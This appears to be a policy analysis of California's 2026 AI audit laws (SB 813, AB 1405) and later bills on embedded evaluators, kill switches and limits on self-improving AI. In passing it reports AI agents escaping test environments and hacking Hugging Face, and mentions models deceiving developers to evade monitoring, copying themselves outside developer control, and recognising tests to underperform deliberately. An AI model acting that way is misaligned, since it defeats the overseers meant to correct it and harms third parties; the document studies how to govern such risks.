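The legal form of the IVO criteria is unclear. AB 1405 expressly lets GovOps adopt regulations through ordinary rulemaking. SB 813 neither grants that power nor exempts the agency from the procedure, and only requires it to publish the criteria on its website. GovOps could argue that it may simply post them, since nobody needs the IVO title to do business. But the ban on underground regulations probably still applies, and an applicant rejected under criteria posted without notice and comment would have a good case. GovOps would be safer treating its duty to develop criteria as an implied power to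 adopt them as regulations. The California Chamber of Commerce raised the same problem with an earlier version of the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The committee suggested linking the standards to formal rulemaking, but the final text does not address the issue.

SB 813 directs GovOps to develop requirements, procedures and criteria, but does not require it to designate any IVO or to decide applications by a deadline. The power to designate appears only in the definition of an IVO.

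AB 1405 gives GovOps more room to write audit rules, mostly through one line that requires registered auditors to follow any additional professional standards the agency adopts on independence, objectivity, integrity, competence or conduct. GovOps could use it to decide who may audit and which ties disqualify an auditor, and perhaps to require specific training for certain kinds of audit. The agency could not create fines, and it could not give auditors access to a model, because neither law requires developers to cooperate.

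The standards would also not apply to many of the most likely auditors. AB 1405 treats licensed accountants and accounting firms as meeting all its independence and competence requirements, including any that GovOps adds, as long as they follow their profession's rules. If GovOps finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which is outside GovOps and investigates under its own procedures. For example, if GovOps required every audit team to include someone who had trained a large model, a specialist AI firm would have to comply but a large accounting firm would not.

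For everyone else, the independence rules are fairly detailed:

- An auditor cannot have a financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgment, though ordinary payment for the audit does not count.
- It cannot audit systems or controls that it designed, built or operated for the client.
- It cannot assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
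- The people doing the audit cannot seek or accept a job with the client while they are working on it.

The 2025 version went further and barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. Under the final law, an auditor can start negotiating for a job at the developer days after finishing a favorable report. This is a serious weakness because developers pay far more than most auditors can, but GovOps could fix it for auditors who are not accountants by adopting a waiting period as an additional standard.

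An audit report under AB 1405 must describe the scope, results and evidence, and suggest remedies for any failings. It must also state what the auditor could not examine and, where the scope covers them, whether the client followed its internal safety protocols. This resembles the narrow kind of audit, which checks whether a developer kept its promises. From 2029, a developer that wanted an outsider to check its compliance with SB 53 would apparently need a registered auditor. The auditor gives the report to the client, and neither has to send it to the state or publish it.

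GovOps will also have to decide who is covered by the ban on unregistered audits. The law defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system for a third party, but it forbids any unregistered "person" to conduct a compliance audit. Read literally, the ban could cover a developer's own compliance department, which could never meet the independence rules. Legislators almost certainly did not intend that, and a short regulation could clarify the point.

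### From private regulators to a title

IVOs come from a theory called regulatory markets, which the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed for AI in 2019. The government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Companies must buy regulation from a licensed regulator of their choice. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government withdraws the license of any that become lax. For this to work, participation must be mandatory, or the riskiest companies can stay out. The government must also be able to tell whether the outcomes are being achieved, or the regulators can compete by being lenient.

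McNerney's first version of SB 813, in 2025, would have rewarded certification instead of requiring it. The Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three-year terms to certify AI models. If a certified model hurt someone, the victim could have recovered damages only by proving intentional misconduct. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of April 2025, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in its certified self-driving software and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer. The committee warned that private certifiers competing for customers would have a reason to lower their standards, and that companies would have a reason not to look for dangers in case they found any.

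McNerney agreed to weaken the reward to a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a court could reject if the evidence showed otherwise. The bill then stalled in the Senate's appropriations committee in May 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). McNerney rewrote it three more times in 2026.

| Version | Who approved the private bodies | Who set safety standards | What a developer could gain | What the state had to know |
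|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Attorney General | The private bodies, under approved plans | Protection from injury claims | Whether a plan would keep risks acceptable |
| January 2026 | A commission in GovOps | The private bodies, now called IVOs | A certificate | The same, and how competing standards compared |
| June 2026 | A commission in the Business and Consumer Services Agency | The commission, in two tiers | A favorable audit at either tier | How to write the standards |
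| Enacted | GovOps | Nobody in particular | A favorable audit, usable as evidence in court | Whether an applicant is skilled and independent |

Under the January version of the bill, the commission would have reviewed standards written by IVOs and others, pointed out gaps and advised state agencies, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). IVOs would still have certified models and revoked the certificates of those that fell short. But the bill no longer included the liability protection, and TechNet, a trade association, complained that the plan "lacks clear incentives".

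The June version required the most of the state. The commission would have written a minimum standard for checking compliance with California law and an advanced standard for systems that substantially exceeded it. IVOs would have applied the advanced standard. After amendments in July, the governor would have appointed two people from AI businesses, an accountant with experience of auditing technology, and an academic who studied AI safety. The Legislature's leaders would have appointed representatives of civil society and of workers, and the Attorney General or a delegate would have filled the seventh seat. The academic's seat was the only one reserved for someone with a research background in AI safety, whereas the nine-member board under SB 1047 had places for experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. The Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough to set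 standards for health care, finance, transportation and every other field that uses AI. The Assembly's privacy committee partly agreed and suggested more staff or specialist working groups.

The choice of the Business and Consumer Services Agency had some merit because it contains the Department of Consumer Affairs, and therefore the Board of Accountancy, so it has expertise in licensing professionals. But the agency only started work on July 1, 2026, and would have taken on the commission in its first year. The Department of Technology, part of GovOps, also objected. It already advises the Legislature on the definitions in SB 53, and expected a second body to make conflicting recommendations and compete for the same experts' time.

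On August 5, the Assembly Committee on Appropriations estimated that the commission would probably cost tens of millions of dollars. On August 24, McNerney removed the commission and gave its work to GovOps. Cost is the most likely reason, although making one agency responsible for everything also made the Department of Technology's complaint easier to address.

The final law dropped most of the provisions that would have made an IVO a regulator. IVOs certify nothing, and the state writes no safety standards for them to apply. GovOps only has to "identify and consider" standards that others have published. The final law also replaced the permanent body of outside members with temporary working groups, and removed the state's express power to make regulations on IVOs and its power to charge them fees. These changes reduced what GovOps must know on the first day, but also removed the people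 who might have taught it the rest.

### One applicant

Suppose a nonprofit with 20 employees applies to become an IVO in 2028. It tests models for biological and cybersecurity risks, many of its staff used to work for frontier developers, and one developer provides 70 percent of its income.

The nonprofit must submit its qualifications, information showing that it meets GovOps's criteria, the benchmarks and methods it plans to use, and documents that let the agency check its claims. An administrator can confirm degrees, past contracts and written policies, but the methods are harder to check. One applicant might propose to measure biological risk with 500 exam questions. A high score would show textbook knowledge of biology, but helping a novice carry out dangerous laboratory work takes more than that. Another applicant might have novices attempt harmless substitute tasks, some with the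 model's help and some without. Someone at GovOps has to know why the second method usually gives better evidence, and whether the applicant has the laboratory, people and statistical skill to use it.

The agency must also consider the nonprofit's independence. A draft of August 24 defined an IVO as having no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assesses. Two days later McNerney removed the word "financial". The change is understandable, because very few organizations test frontier models and some of them may have only a handful of customers. The enacted law allows payment at market rates, but it forbids payments that depend on the result and requires an IVO to keep financial relationships from affecting its decisions. Losing one unhappy client could still close an IVO, so GovOps has to decide whether getting 70 percent of its income from one developer is too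 much. A limit on that share would be easy to write and to check, and GovOps could lower it as the market grows.

After designation, the nonprofit needs customers. A developer that hires it decides by contract which version of the model it may test, for how long, and whether it may publish anything. GovOps receives a yearly report that summarizes the nonprofit's methods and lists changes in its funding, governance and application details, but SB 813 does not require the report to include any assessment results. The nonprofit can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material from the report, but must keep the full version for five years.

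Suppose the nonprofit concludes that a model cannot help much with a biological weapon, and a few months later a university team shows that it can. SB 813 creates no way to complain about an IVO, so GovOps might learn of this from the news. It would have to consider whether the nonprofit broke a relevant standard, misrepresented something, had a conflict of interest, kept poor records, let its security lapse or behaved in a way that casts doubt on its competence. Even competent testers can miss a capability, so someone at GovOps would need to read the test logs and judge whether the testers had tried hard enough.

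The agency has no clear right to those logs under SB 813. AB 1405 lets it obtain information after a complaint, but only about registered auditors suspected of breaking that law. An organization that tests models without auditing a client's compliance controls may not need to register. GovOps could make access to full test records a condition of designation. It should probably do so from the start, since existing IVOs would resist it later. Even then, its only penalty would be to suspend or end the designation, and the nonprofit could continue to test models and sell its reports.

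Other designs give officials more information. According to the Assembly's privacy committee, Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year and give it all the materials it reasonably needs. The state's Attorney General and emergency management agency can read the full audit report. A federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would create a national center to license independent verification organizations, receive their audit results and refer problems for enforcement. Under either plan, a regulator could compare different auditors' findings and identify any auditor that never reported a problem.

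### The case for the laws, and the case against

According to CalMatters, Fathom, the policy group that sponsored SB 813, expects IVOs to update their tests as quickly as the technology changes, put experts in charge of standards, give careful companies a market advantage, and create a framework that other states can share. The first argument is the most convincing, because an IVO can replace an outdated test in a week, while GovOps would have to amend a regulation. The market advantage is more doubtful, since it requires customers to care which IVO assessed a model and to know which IVOs are strict. Fathom made these arguments for earlier versions of the bill, in which an IVO's approval was more valuable.

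McNerney has called for standards that outside experts and academics can adapt as AI changes. In a statement quoted by CIO Dive, he warned that AI "poses significant risks" without "effective guardrails". *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan) Artificial intelligence* (2026), a letter from the philanthropic group Omidyar Network, supported both bills as a package. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group that also supported AB 1405, noted that many companies would soon need risk assessments and would not know where to find a qualified auditor.

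Anthropic was the only frontier developer on either bill's list of supporters. It distinguished auditors, who check a company's internal controls, from IVOs, which can "check the homework" by testing the model. Its support carries some weight because it develops models that IVOs would test. But backing a voluntary scheme commits a supporter to little, and Anthropic had already published a stricter framework in June 2026. That framework would require developers to give outside evaluators access to their most capable models and unredacted risk reports. Evaluators could publish their disagreements, and government or pooled funding could reduce their dependence on any one developer. SB 813 contains none of these provisions. A-LIGN, a company that sells compliance audits, also backed AB 1405 and could expect more business from it.

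Opposition came mainly from trade associations, including the Business Software Alliance (BSA), the Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, which argued that AI auditing was too immature for a state framework. In a joint letter, the Chamber, TechNet and two other groups called the field "virtually non-existent" and said that auditors needed clear standards, duties of confidentiality and consequences for misconduct. The Assembly's privacy committee took this as a reason to build a state framework. Because AB 1405 provides much of what the four groups listed, their opposition to it looks partly tactical. BSA was more consistent. It wanted California to rely on international standards and accreditation, in which an established body checks the competence of testing organizations. The final text of SB 813 partly adopts this approach by requiring GovOps to follow existing audit standards where practicable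 and to accept equivalent work done for other purposes.

BSA also objected that SB 813 lacks adequate safeguards to ensure that IVOs are competent. This is largely true, because the law leaves GovOps to write the safeguards. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the law makes it relevant, but not conclusive, that an audit followed a standard "identified" under the law. BSA feared that this would lead juries to expect a voluntary audit. That might be good, since it would give careless developers a reason to hire an IVO. But it would also give weight in court to whatever standards GovOps identified, so the agency should choose them as carefully as it would a binding rule.

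The cost estimates are old or missing. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), GovOps expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on the registry. It made that estimate before the bill included standards of conduct or the power to investigate. Even the low figure exceeds the $4.1 million in salaries for the Secretary's office outside its education-records project. GovOps can charge auditors up to the reasonable cost, but if 100 registered, each would have to pay $50,000 a year to cover $5 million, which a small nonprofit might not be able to afford. The Legislature would have to subsidize the registry or accept that mostly large firms would join.

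The Assembly's analysis of the final SB 813 listed the cost as "unknown". The earlier estimate of tens of millions of dollars covered expert contractors, commission staff, a website for proposed standards and formal rulemaking. GovOps should need much less now that it doesn't have to write the standards, but it still has to run working groups, assess applicants and update its criteria. Neither bill appropriated any money. AB 1405's fees can be spent only on carrying out that law, so the IVO program will depend on the state's general budget.

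### Is it easier to choose testers than to write tests?

The final version of SB 813 rests on the idea that an agency can recognize good testers even if it can't write good tests. Patients choose surgeons in a similar way, but they rely on medical schools, examinations and licensing boards full of doctors, and AI testing has few equivalents. The Assembly's privacy committee found in 2025 that individuals could already earn auditing certificates from several professional bodies. These certificates mostly come from internal auditing and cybersecurity, and would be little evidence that someone can find a hidden capability in a frontier model.

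Choosing among applicants is still easier in some ways. GovOps might receive a dozen applications, and could pay three outside specialists to spend a week on each. That is much less work than writing a test for every serious risk, defending it against developers' comments and revising it every few months. The agency can also read an applicant's published work and consult other governments that have hired it. Much of the decision concerns contracts, funding and security, which lawyers and ordinary auditors understand.

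GovOps could also test applicants directly. Regulators of medical laboratories send out samples whose contents they already know and check which laboratories identify them correctly. GovOps could similarly commission a model with a concealed dangerous ability, or a harmless stand-in for one, and ask each applicant to find it. It would need experts to build the model but could read the results without them. GovOps would learn more from this test than from an application form, though finding one hidden ability wouldn't prove that an applicant could find others, and GovOps would need new models as answers leaked.

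The advantage shrinks once IVOs start work. One IVO might spend 400 hours trying to get dangerous help from each model, while another spends 40 and charges a tenth as much. Both have qualified staff and sound policies, and both produce confident reports. A developer that wants a quick, favorable answer will hire the second. To object, GovOps would have to decide how much effort is enough, which is one of the hardest questions in writing a test standard. The agency can designate the first IVOs without knowing the answer, but it will need to know it later.

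SB 813 makes the task larger because it covers all kinds of AI. An organization that tests frontier models for biological risks may know nothing about bias in hiring software or errors in medical imaging, yet the law offers a single designation for all these fields. As its registry and criteria develop, GovOps could limit each designation to a specialty and start with the few fields where it can find competent reviewers.

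### How much power private bodies can hold

California courts allow the Legislature to delegate the execution of its policies, within limits. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the California Supreme Court held that legislators must resolve the fundamental policy questions themselves and provide an effective way to ensure that others follow their decisions. Courts are more suspicious of delegation to private parties with something to gain. In *Blumenthal v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1962), the state Supreme Court struck down a requirement that new dispensing opticians first work under an established one, because it let established opticians keep out competitors.

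The first version of SB 813 came close to these limits. A coalition of consumer and technology groups told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill would "privatize government regulatory authority". They objected that it let private bodies decide what level of risk was acceptable, gave the Attorney General too little guidance for approving those bodies, and made it hard to remove one that performed badly. They also doubted that any American organization, except perhaps Fathom itself, could meet the qualifications. Later amendments required the Attorney General to adopt regulations on minimum standards and conflicts of interest. When the commission replaced the Attorney General, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses described the bill as letting an IVO adopt regulations, although the official digest gave that power to the commission. This was probably a slip, but giving a private body the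 power to make binding law would have been very hard to defend in court.

The enacted law largely avoids the problem. GovOps decides which organizations are IVOs, but their opinions bind nobody. That would change if the Legislature required developers to get an IVO's approval before releasing a model, or let IVOs choose the standards that developers must meet. An IVO could then keep one developer's product off the market, possibly while getting most of its funding from another.

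Such a law would be safer if the Legislature itself decided which risks mattered and how much protection it wanted, and if developers could appeal to GovOps. The agency would also need the power to reject a standard that was too weak, since a developer that passed an easy test would have no reason to appeal. In both cases, GovOps would need staff who could review technical findings, sometimes overrule them, and explain to a court why the IVO was wrong.

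## The November 2026 state report and the bills that followed

Nine days after signing SB 813, Newsom asked GovOps to consider a compulsory system. His executive order of September 18, 2026 gave the agency two months to bring in outside experts, consult Cal OES and recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. GovOps published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18. Legislators introduced more than a dozen AI bills on December 7, the first day of the new session, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). The most important for audit rules is AB 1, which would place state-assigned experts, called embedded evaluators, inside the largest frontier developers. According to its author's summary, which does not mention GovOps, the bill would give emergency powers to Cal OES.

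### What Newsom asked for

By September, AI agents had repeatedly escaped from test environments and broken into other organizations' systems. In the best-known case, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) lists four changes for the experts to consider:

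- requiring frontier developers to host an IVO on site for regular audits and evaluations
- requiring verification of the documents that developers file, against standards that an IVO considers adequate
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an IVO would keep checking
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include losses of control.

IVOs would have done most of the technical work under the first three. GovOps would have chosen the IVOs but written few technical rules of its own. The governor's office also said California might require outside parties to write developers' safety plans. That idea would need limits, because an IVO that wrote a plan and then checked compliance with it would be auditing its own work, which AB 1405 forbids registered auditors to do.

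The fourth change addresses a gap in SB 53, which counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An agent's break-in to another company's servers may not qualify if nobody is hurt. The law also covers models that deceive their developers to evade monitoring, but only if the behavior shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which a company's lawyers could dispute for weeks. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary of AB 1, *ASSURE Act* (2026), calls it unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met the reporting threshold. Much of what the public knows about those incidents comes from voluntary company disclosures.

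### The advisers and their recommendations

Four people advised GovOps. Jason Goldman, an early product leader at Google and Twitter, was the first White House chief digital officer. Gillian Hadfield is the law professor who helped devise regulatory markets. Alondra Nelson is a former acting director of the White House science office, and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor, advised the U.S. AI Safety Institute. They know a great deal about how governments handle new technology, but the governor's announcement lists no experience building or testing frontier models for any of them. Such experience was not very important for a report on what powers the state should have, but it would be more important for writing a rule on testing.

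GovOps met its deadline, so it can evidently produce a policy report quickly with borrowed experts. But an audit rule, unlike a report, has to go through public comment and legal review by OAL, and people can sue to overturn it. The experts may have left by then.

Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the recommendations, the first of which is that the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards for all AI companies. The final version of SB 813 had the state choose testers and left others to write the standards. The recommendation could still fit Hadfield's theory if the state set only the outcomes, such as an acceptable level of risk, and let IVOs choose the methods. If the state also prescribes tests, someone in government has to write them.

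The phrase "all AI companies" is also so broad that it could include a three-person company that sells a scheduling app built on someone else's model. A sensible baseline for that company might require it only to name the model, keep records and report serious incidents. Standards for testing biological risks make sense mainly for frontier developers, so the state would probably need at least two sets of rules.

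The second recommendation is independent testing and verification through all stages of training, development and deployment. The reasoning is sound, because developers use new models internally before they sell them. The Hugging Face attack happened during testing, so a check just before release would have come too late. But the rule would have to specify when to test a model that is still changing. It could require a new round of tests whenever the computing used in training had doubled. A model growing from 10^25 to 10^26 operations would then go through three rounds. Testers would also need access to unfinished models, which developers guard closely. Later training can add abilities, so a reassuring result might not stay valid.

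GovOps also recommended wider incident reporting and "verified" protocols for developers to contain or shut down their own models. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) explains that this power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. The state would therefore act only as a last resort, but officials would still have to judge, perhaps within hours, whether the company's own response was good enough. A mistake in either direction could do harm, and a shutdown order would also cut off any hospital, bank or software company that relied on the model.

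The last recommendation is a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office describes as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. Read literally, that definition would be easy to evade by having one engineer approve each design. A workable limit needs to be based on something outsiders can measure, such as the computing power spent on AI research. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that one supporter, Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, said the recommendation included a ban. A ban mostly needs a good definition, but a cap also needs a numerical limit that someone keeps revising.

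Under the governor's recommendations, "the state" would set standards and order shutdowns, but the list doesn't specify an agency, staff or budget. AB 1 specifies some of these.

### AB 1 and the embedded evaluators

AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, would rewrite SB 53. The advocacy groups Secure AI Project and Encode AI are sponsoring it, and Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a coauthor. According to *RTFB*, a close reading of the bill by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), AB 1 would lower the threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 computing operations to 10^25 and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk.

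The strictest duties would fall on large frontier developers, which Bauer-Kahan's summary defines as those spending more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. SB 53 instead uses a threshold of $500 million in revenue. The change to spending makes sense because a well-funded laboratory can build a dangerous model without any revenue.

Developers would have to assess each frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, and again before releasing it. They would have to report a critical safety incident within 24 hours instead of 15 days, and within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The bill would divide the state's work as follows.

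| Task | Who would do it | What depends on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Writing rules for evaluators | Bauer-Kahan's summary does not say | What evaluators may see, and when they must raise an alarm |
| Selecting and assigning evaluators | The state; the summary names no agency | How much influence developers have over who checks them |
| Paying evaluators | The summary does not say | Whether evaluators depend on the company they watch |
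| Issuing emergency orders | Cal OES | How fast the state can act, and on whose technical advice |
| Running a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center | Section 13 of the bill deals with the center; the summary gives it no duties | Whether the state gets technical staff of its own |

An embedded evaluator would see much more than a yearly auditor. If a developer promised to pause training when a model became good at finding software vulnerabilities, a yearly auditor would learn from the records months later whether it had kept the promise. An evaluator in the building could read the test results the same day, ask the engineers why they stopped a test early, and notice if managers overruled the safety staff. Having the state assign the evaluator would also avoid the main weakness of SB 813, which is that developers could shop for a lenient checker.

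Embedding evaluators settles some of the hardest parts of an audit rule, such as when the checking takes place, but not how much testing is enough. If the evaluator thinks 40 hours of testing was too little and the developer disagrees, the evaluator needs either a standard to cite or the authority to decide. Without a standard, two developers could get different treatment because they had different evaluators. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, limits this problem by using its own employees and giving them an inspection manual. Someone in California would have to write a similar manual.

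Evaluators who work inside a company may also be captured, meaning that they come to serve the industry they oversee. An evaluator who eats lunch with the same engineers for three years may start to see the company's deadlines as reasonable, or hope for a job there. The state could rotate evaluators and require them to wait before joining a developer. It could also collect fees from developers and pay the evaluators itself, so that none of them depended directly on the company. These are ordinary rules that GovOps's lawyers could draft.

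Using the emergency power requires different skills. Cal OES could order a developer to contain an incident or disclose information about one, but it would have difficulty knowing when to do so. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach in companies' published safety frameworks. It also found that containing such an incident would require advances in technical AI safety. If a model has copied itself to computers outside the developer's control, an order to the developer may achieve little.

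Cal OES already coordinates responses to wildfires and earthquakes, so it's used to acting at night on incomplete information. In those emergencies, it can call fire scientists and seismologists and draw on a long record of past disasters. But for AI incidents, it would probably have to rely on the embedded evaluator, the developer and whatever experts it could hire.

### The limits that SB 27 would have an agency set

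State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would require much more technical judgment. According to Mowshowitz, it would cap the share of a developer's computing used for AI research and development, set minimum spending on safety and security, and require a delay before a developer can use a new model for AI research. The government could also limit how fast models' capabilities grow, or set an absolute ceiling on them, and would decide how these limits change over time.

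According to White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, developers would have to publish monthly reports on how they divided computing power between safety research and advancing their models. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. Cal OES could limit the deployment of frontier models and require companies to do more research on risks.

The delay would probably be the easiest limit to enforce, because an evaluator could compare the date a model was ready with the date researchers started using it. The rule would still need to define what counts as a new model, or a developer could retrain an old one every week and say that the waiting period had already passed.

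A minimum for safety spending is harder to check because the same work can make a model both safer and more capable. Research on how a model stores information, for example, might help engineers detect deception and also improve the model. A developer has a reason to count all such work as safety spending.

Another problem with the cap on computing for AI research is that the amount it allows grows as a developer adds chips. Suppose the cap is 20 percent and a developer owns 100,000 chips, so it can use 20,000 for AI research. A year later it owns 200,000 and can use 40,000. Its research effort has doubled, probably more than doubled if the newer chips are faster, without ever exceeding the cap. To prevent this, the agency would have to keep cutting the percentage or add an absolute limit. According to Mowshowitz, Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee who writes about AI, liked AB 1 but worried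 about fractional caps as a metric.

Limits on capability would be the hardest rules to write. The agency would need a measure that stayed meaningful as models improved. A high score could cost developers money, and they could train a model to do well on everything except the official test. A capable model might even recognize the test and deliberately underperform. An agency that could set such a limit well could easily write an ordinary audit rule.

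Changing the limits would also be hard under California's rulemaking procedure, since a new limit could be a year out of date when it took effect. The Legislature could let the agency change limits by order, within a range fixed by statute, and give developers a quick appeal. That would be faster, but it would give a few officials a lot of power, so they would need good technical advice.

A moratorium would require setting fewer numbers. SB 11 would impose one outright, and KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) says the Senate package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Someone would still have to define self-improvement, since most frontier developers already use AI in their research.

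### What GovOps would keep

If the bills pass roughly as these summaries describe them, GovOps would keep its duties under the 2026 laws: designating IVOs, running the registry of AI auditors and setting professional standards for auditors who are not accountants. It would not issue emergency orders, and it would lose the role that Newsom's September order seemed to be preparing for it, picking the IVOs placed inside the laboratories. Neither Bauer-Kahan's summary of AB 1 nor White's account of SB 27 assigns the agency a role.

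GovOps might regain part of that role if the Legislature required the state to draw its embedded evaluators from designated IVOs, since GovOps's criteria would then determine who was eligible. AB 1405 may also cover embedded evaluators. From 2029, it bans unregistered people from auditing AI for compliance with California law, and an evaluator who checks whether a developer obeys the ASSURE Act may be conducting such an audit. If so, GovOps's standards of conduct would apply to people whom another body had assigned, and the two bodies could disagree about a conflict of interest. Legislators could prevent this with one sentence that either exempts evaluators from AB 1405 or requires both bodies to use GovOps's standards.

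Without such a link, the IVO program could lose many of its most valuable customers. A large developer with a state evaluator on site has less reason to pay for a second, voluntary assessment. IVOs might still find work with smaller developers, or with companies that buy AI systems and want to know whether those systems are safe. That work would be useful, but Newsom sped up the program to get oversight of frontier models.

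### One agency or several?

There are good reasons to divide the work among agencies. Cal OES, unlike GovOps, has staff on duty at all hours, and the Attorney General has litigators. An agency that approved an evaluator or accepted a developer's tests may be slow to admit a mistake, so it helps if a different agency can order a shutdown. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* likewise recommends that the White House set clear roles for federal agencies so that each can specialize.

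But IFP also recommends a strong technical center. IFP would give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, about 20 times what the GovOps Secretary's office spends on salaries outside its education-records project. Other agencies could then specialize because they could send their technical questions to the center. California has no such center yet, and dividing a handful of experts among four or five bodies would leave each with one or two.

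An emergency would show the weakness. Suppose an embedded evaluator notices at 2 a.m. that an agent has left its test environment, and the developer tells the state that it has the problem under control. Cal OES has to decide whether to believe the developer, but the people who could help are spread across several bodies. The evaluator knows the system but may report to another body, the Department of Technology has studied the definitions, GovOps knows which outside testers are good, and the Attorney General may be suing the company and unwilling to share evidence. The agent would keep working while officials tried to reach one another.

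The opposite design gives nearly everything to one examiner. In ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for federal law, the government sets the standards, tests models and inspects developers' safety practices from the outset. Accredited private verifiers could help later, but only the government could impose binding consequences. Its emergency power would be subject to prompt court review, a sensible protection in any design because a wrongful shutdown could cost a developer an enormous sum in a week. The drawback is that the whole system would fail if the examiner became too close to the industry or lost its best staff.

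California would probably do better to divide the legal powers and keep the technical staff together. Cal OES could issue the orders, the Attorney General could sue, and GovOps could manage registration. One group of engineers could serve all three and supervise the embedded evaluators. The Preparedness Center would be the natural place for them. If AB 1 puts them there, funds them and requires them to advise GovOps, it would supply much of what the 2026 laws left out.

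### Who wants this

Governor-elect Becerra takes office in January 2027 and wants to build on the November report. In a statement that Newsroom America reproduces, he said that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety." He has promised to move quickly but has not said which agency should assess safety. In the same announcement, AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, praised the report and urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers. Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of Fathom, called the report a detailed roadmap for putting independent oversight into practice. The governor's office collected these comments, so the lack of criticism among them is little evidence of how widely the report is supported.

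Attorney General Rob Bonta is sponsoring both AB 1 and SB 27, which attorneys general do for only a few bills a year. He has also sued OpenAI, claiming that it failed to secure and monitor the models that attacked Hugging Face, according to White, and his office continues to check compliance with SB 53. The lawsuit supports the case for AB 1 in one respect, since a prosecutor can punish a company after an attack but would rather someone had been checking on the company beforehand.

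Some employees of the developers have supported the bills, speaking for themselves. Mowshowitz found that Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supported both, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called them urgent and hoped that Google would back them. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare* describes a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the U.S. government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The letter supports the aim of SB 27 more than its method, since California cannot negotiate with other countries.

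OpenAI has set out its own proposals in *a blueprint for a federal framework*. The company sees early signs of recursive self-improvement and expects it to create problems that "existing institutions are not equipped to address". It also praises independent oversight. California could take this as a reason to build better institutions, but the company's preference for federal rules weighs against building them at the state level.

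Mowshowitz expects critics to say that the bills protect the largest developers from competition, and he disagrees because the restrictions would fall on those companies. He is probably right about AB 1, whose strictest duties start at $100 million of yearly research spending. He supports AB 1 expecting legislators to fix its technical issues. He writes that he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27 a year ago because he feared the state would carry it out badly or go too far. He endorses it now because he thinks the danger is close enough to justify that risk, so he hasn't concluded that California can set these limits well.

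### The White House accord and federal preemption

Federal officials have been building a separate system of audits. In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) described a confidential process between the White House and AI companies. On September 29, President Trump and a group of companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence," as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

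Under the accord's new deadlines, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Internal controls are a company's procedures for making sure its staff do what they should, so these audits may be closer to the narrow kind than to a test of the models.

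The largest developers will have chosen their auditors four months before Newsom's deadline for the IVO criteria, and those auditors will have started working to a federal standard. GovOps could save a lot of effort by accepting that standard where it is good enough, as SB 813 encourages, but it should first compare the standard with its own needs. Companies will prefer one audit to two, and those that have already passed the federal audit will say that California's repeats it.

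A voluntary accord does not override state law, but Congress could pass a law that preempts, or displaces, state rules. A budget bill in 2025 included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to draft legislation that would preempt them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law on its own, so the task force has to persuade judges. White noted that Congress had still not agreed on national safety rules when California's new session opened.

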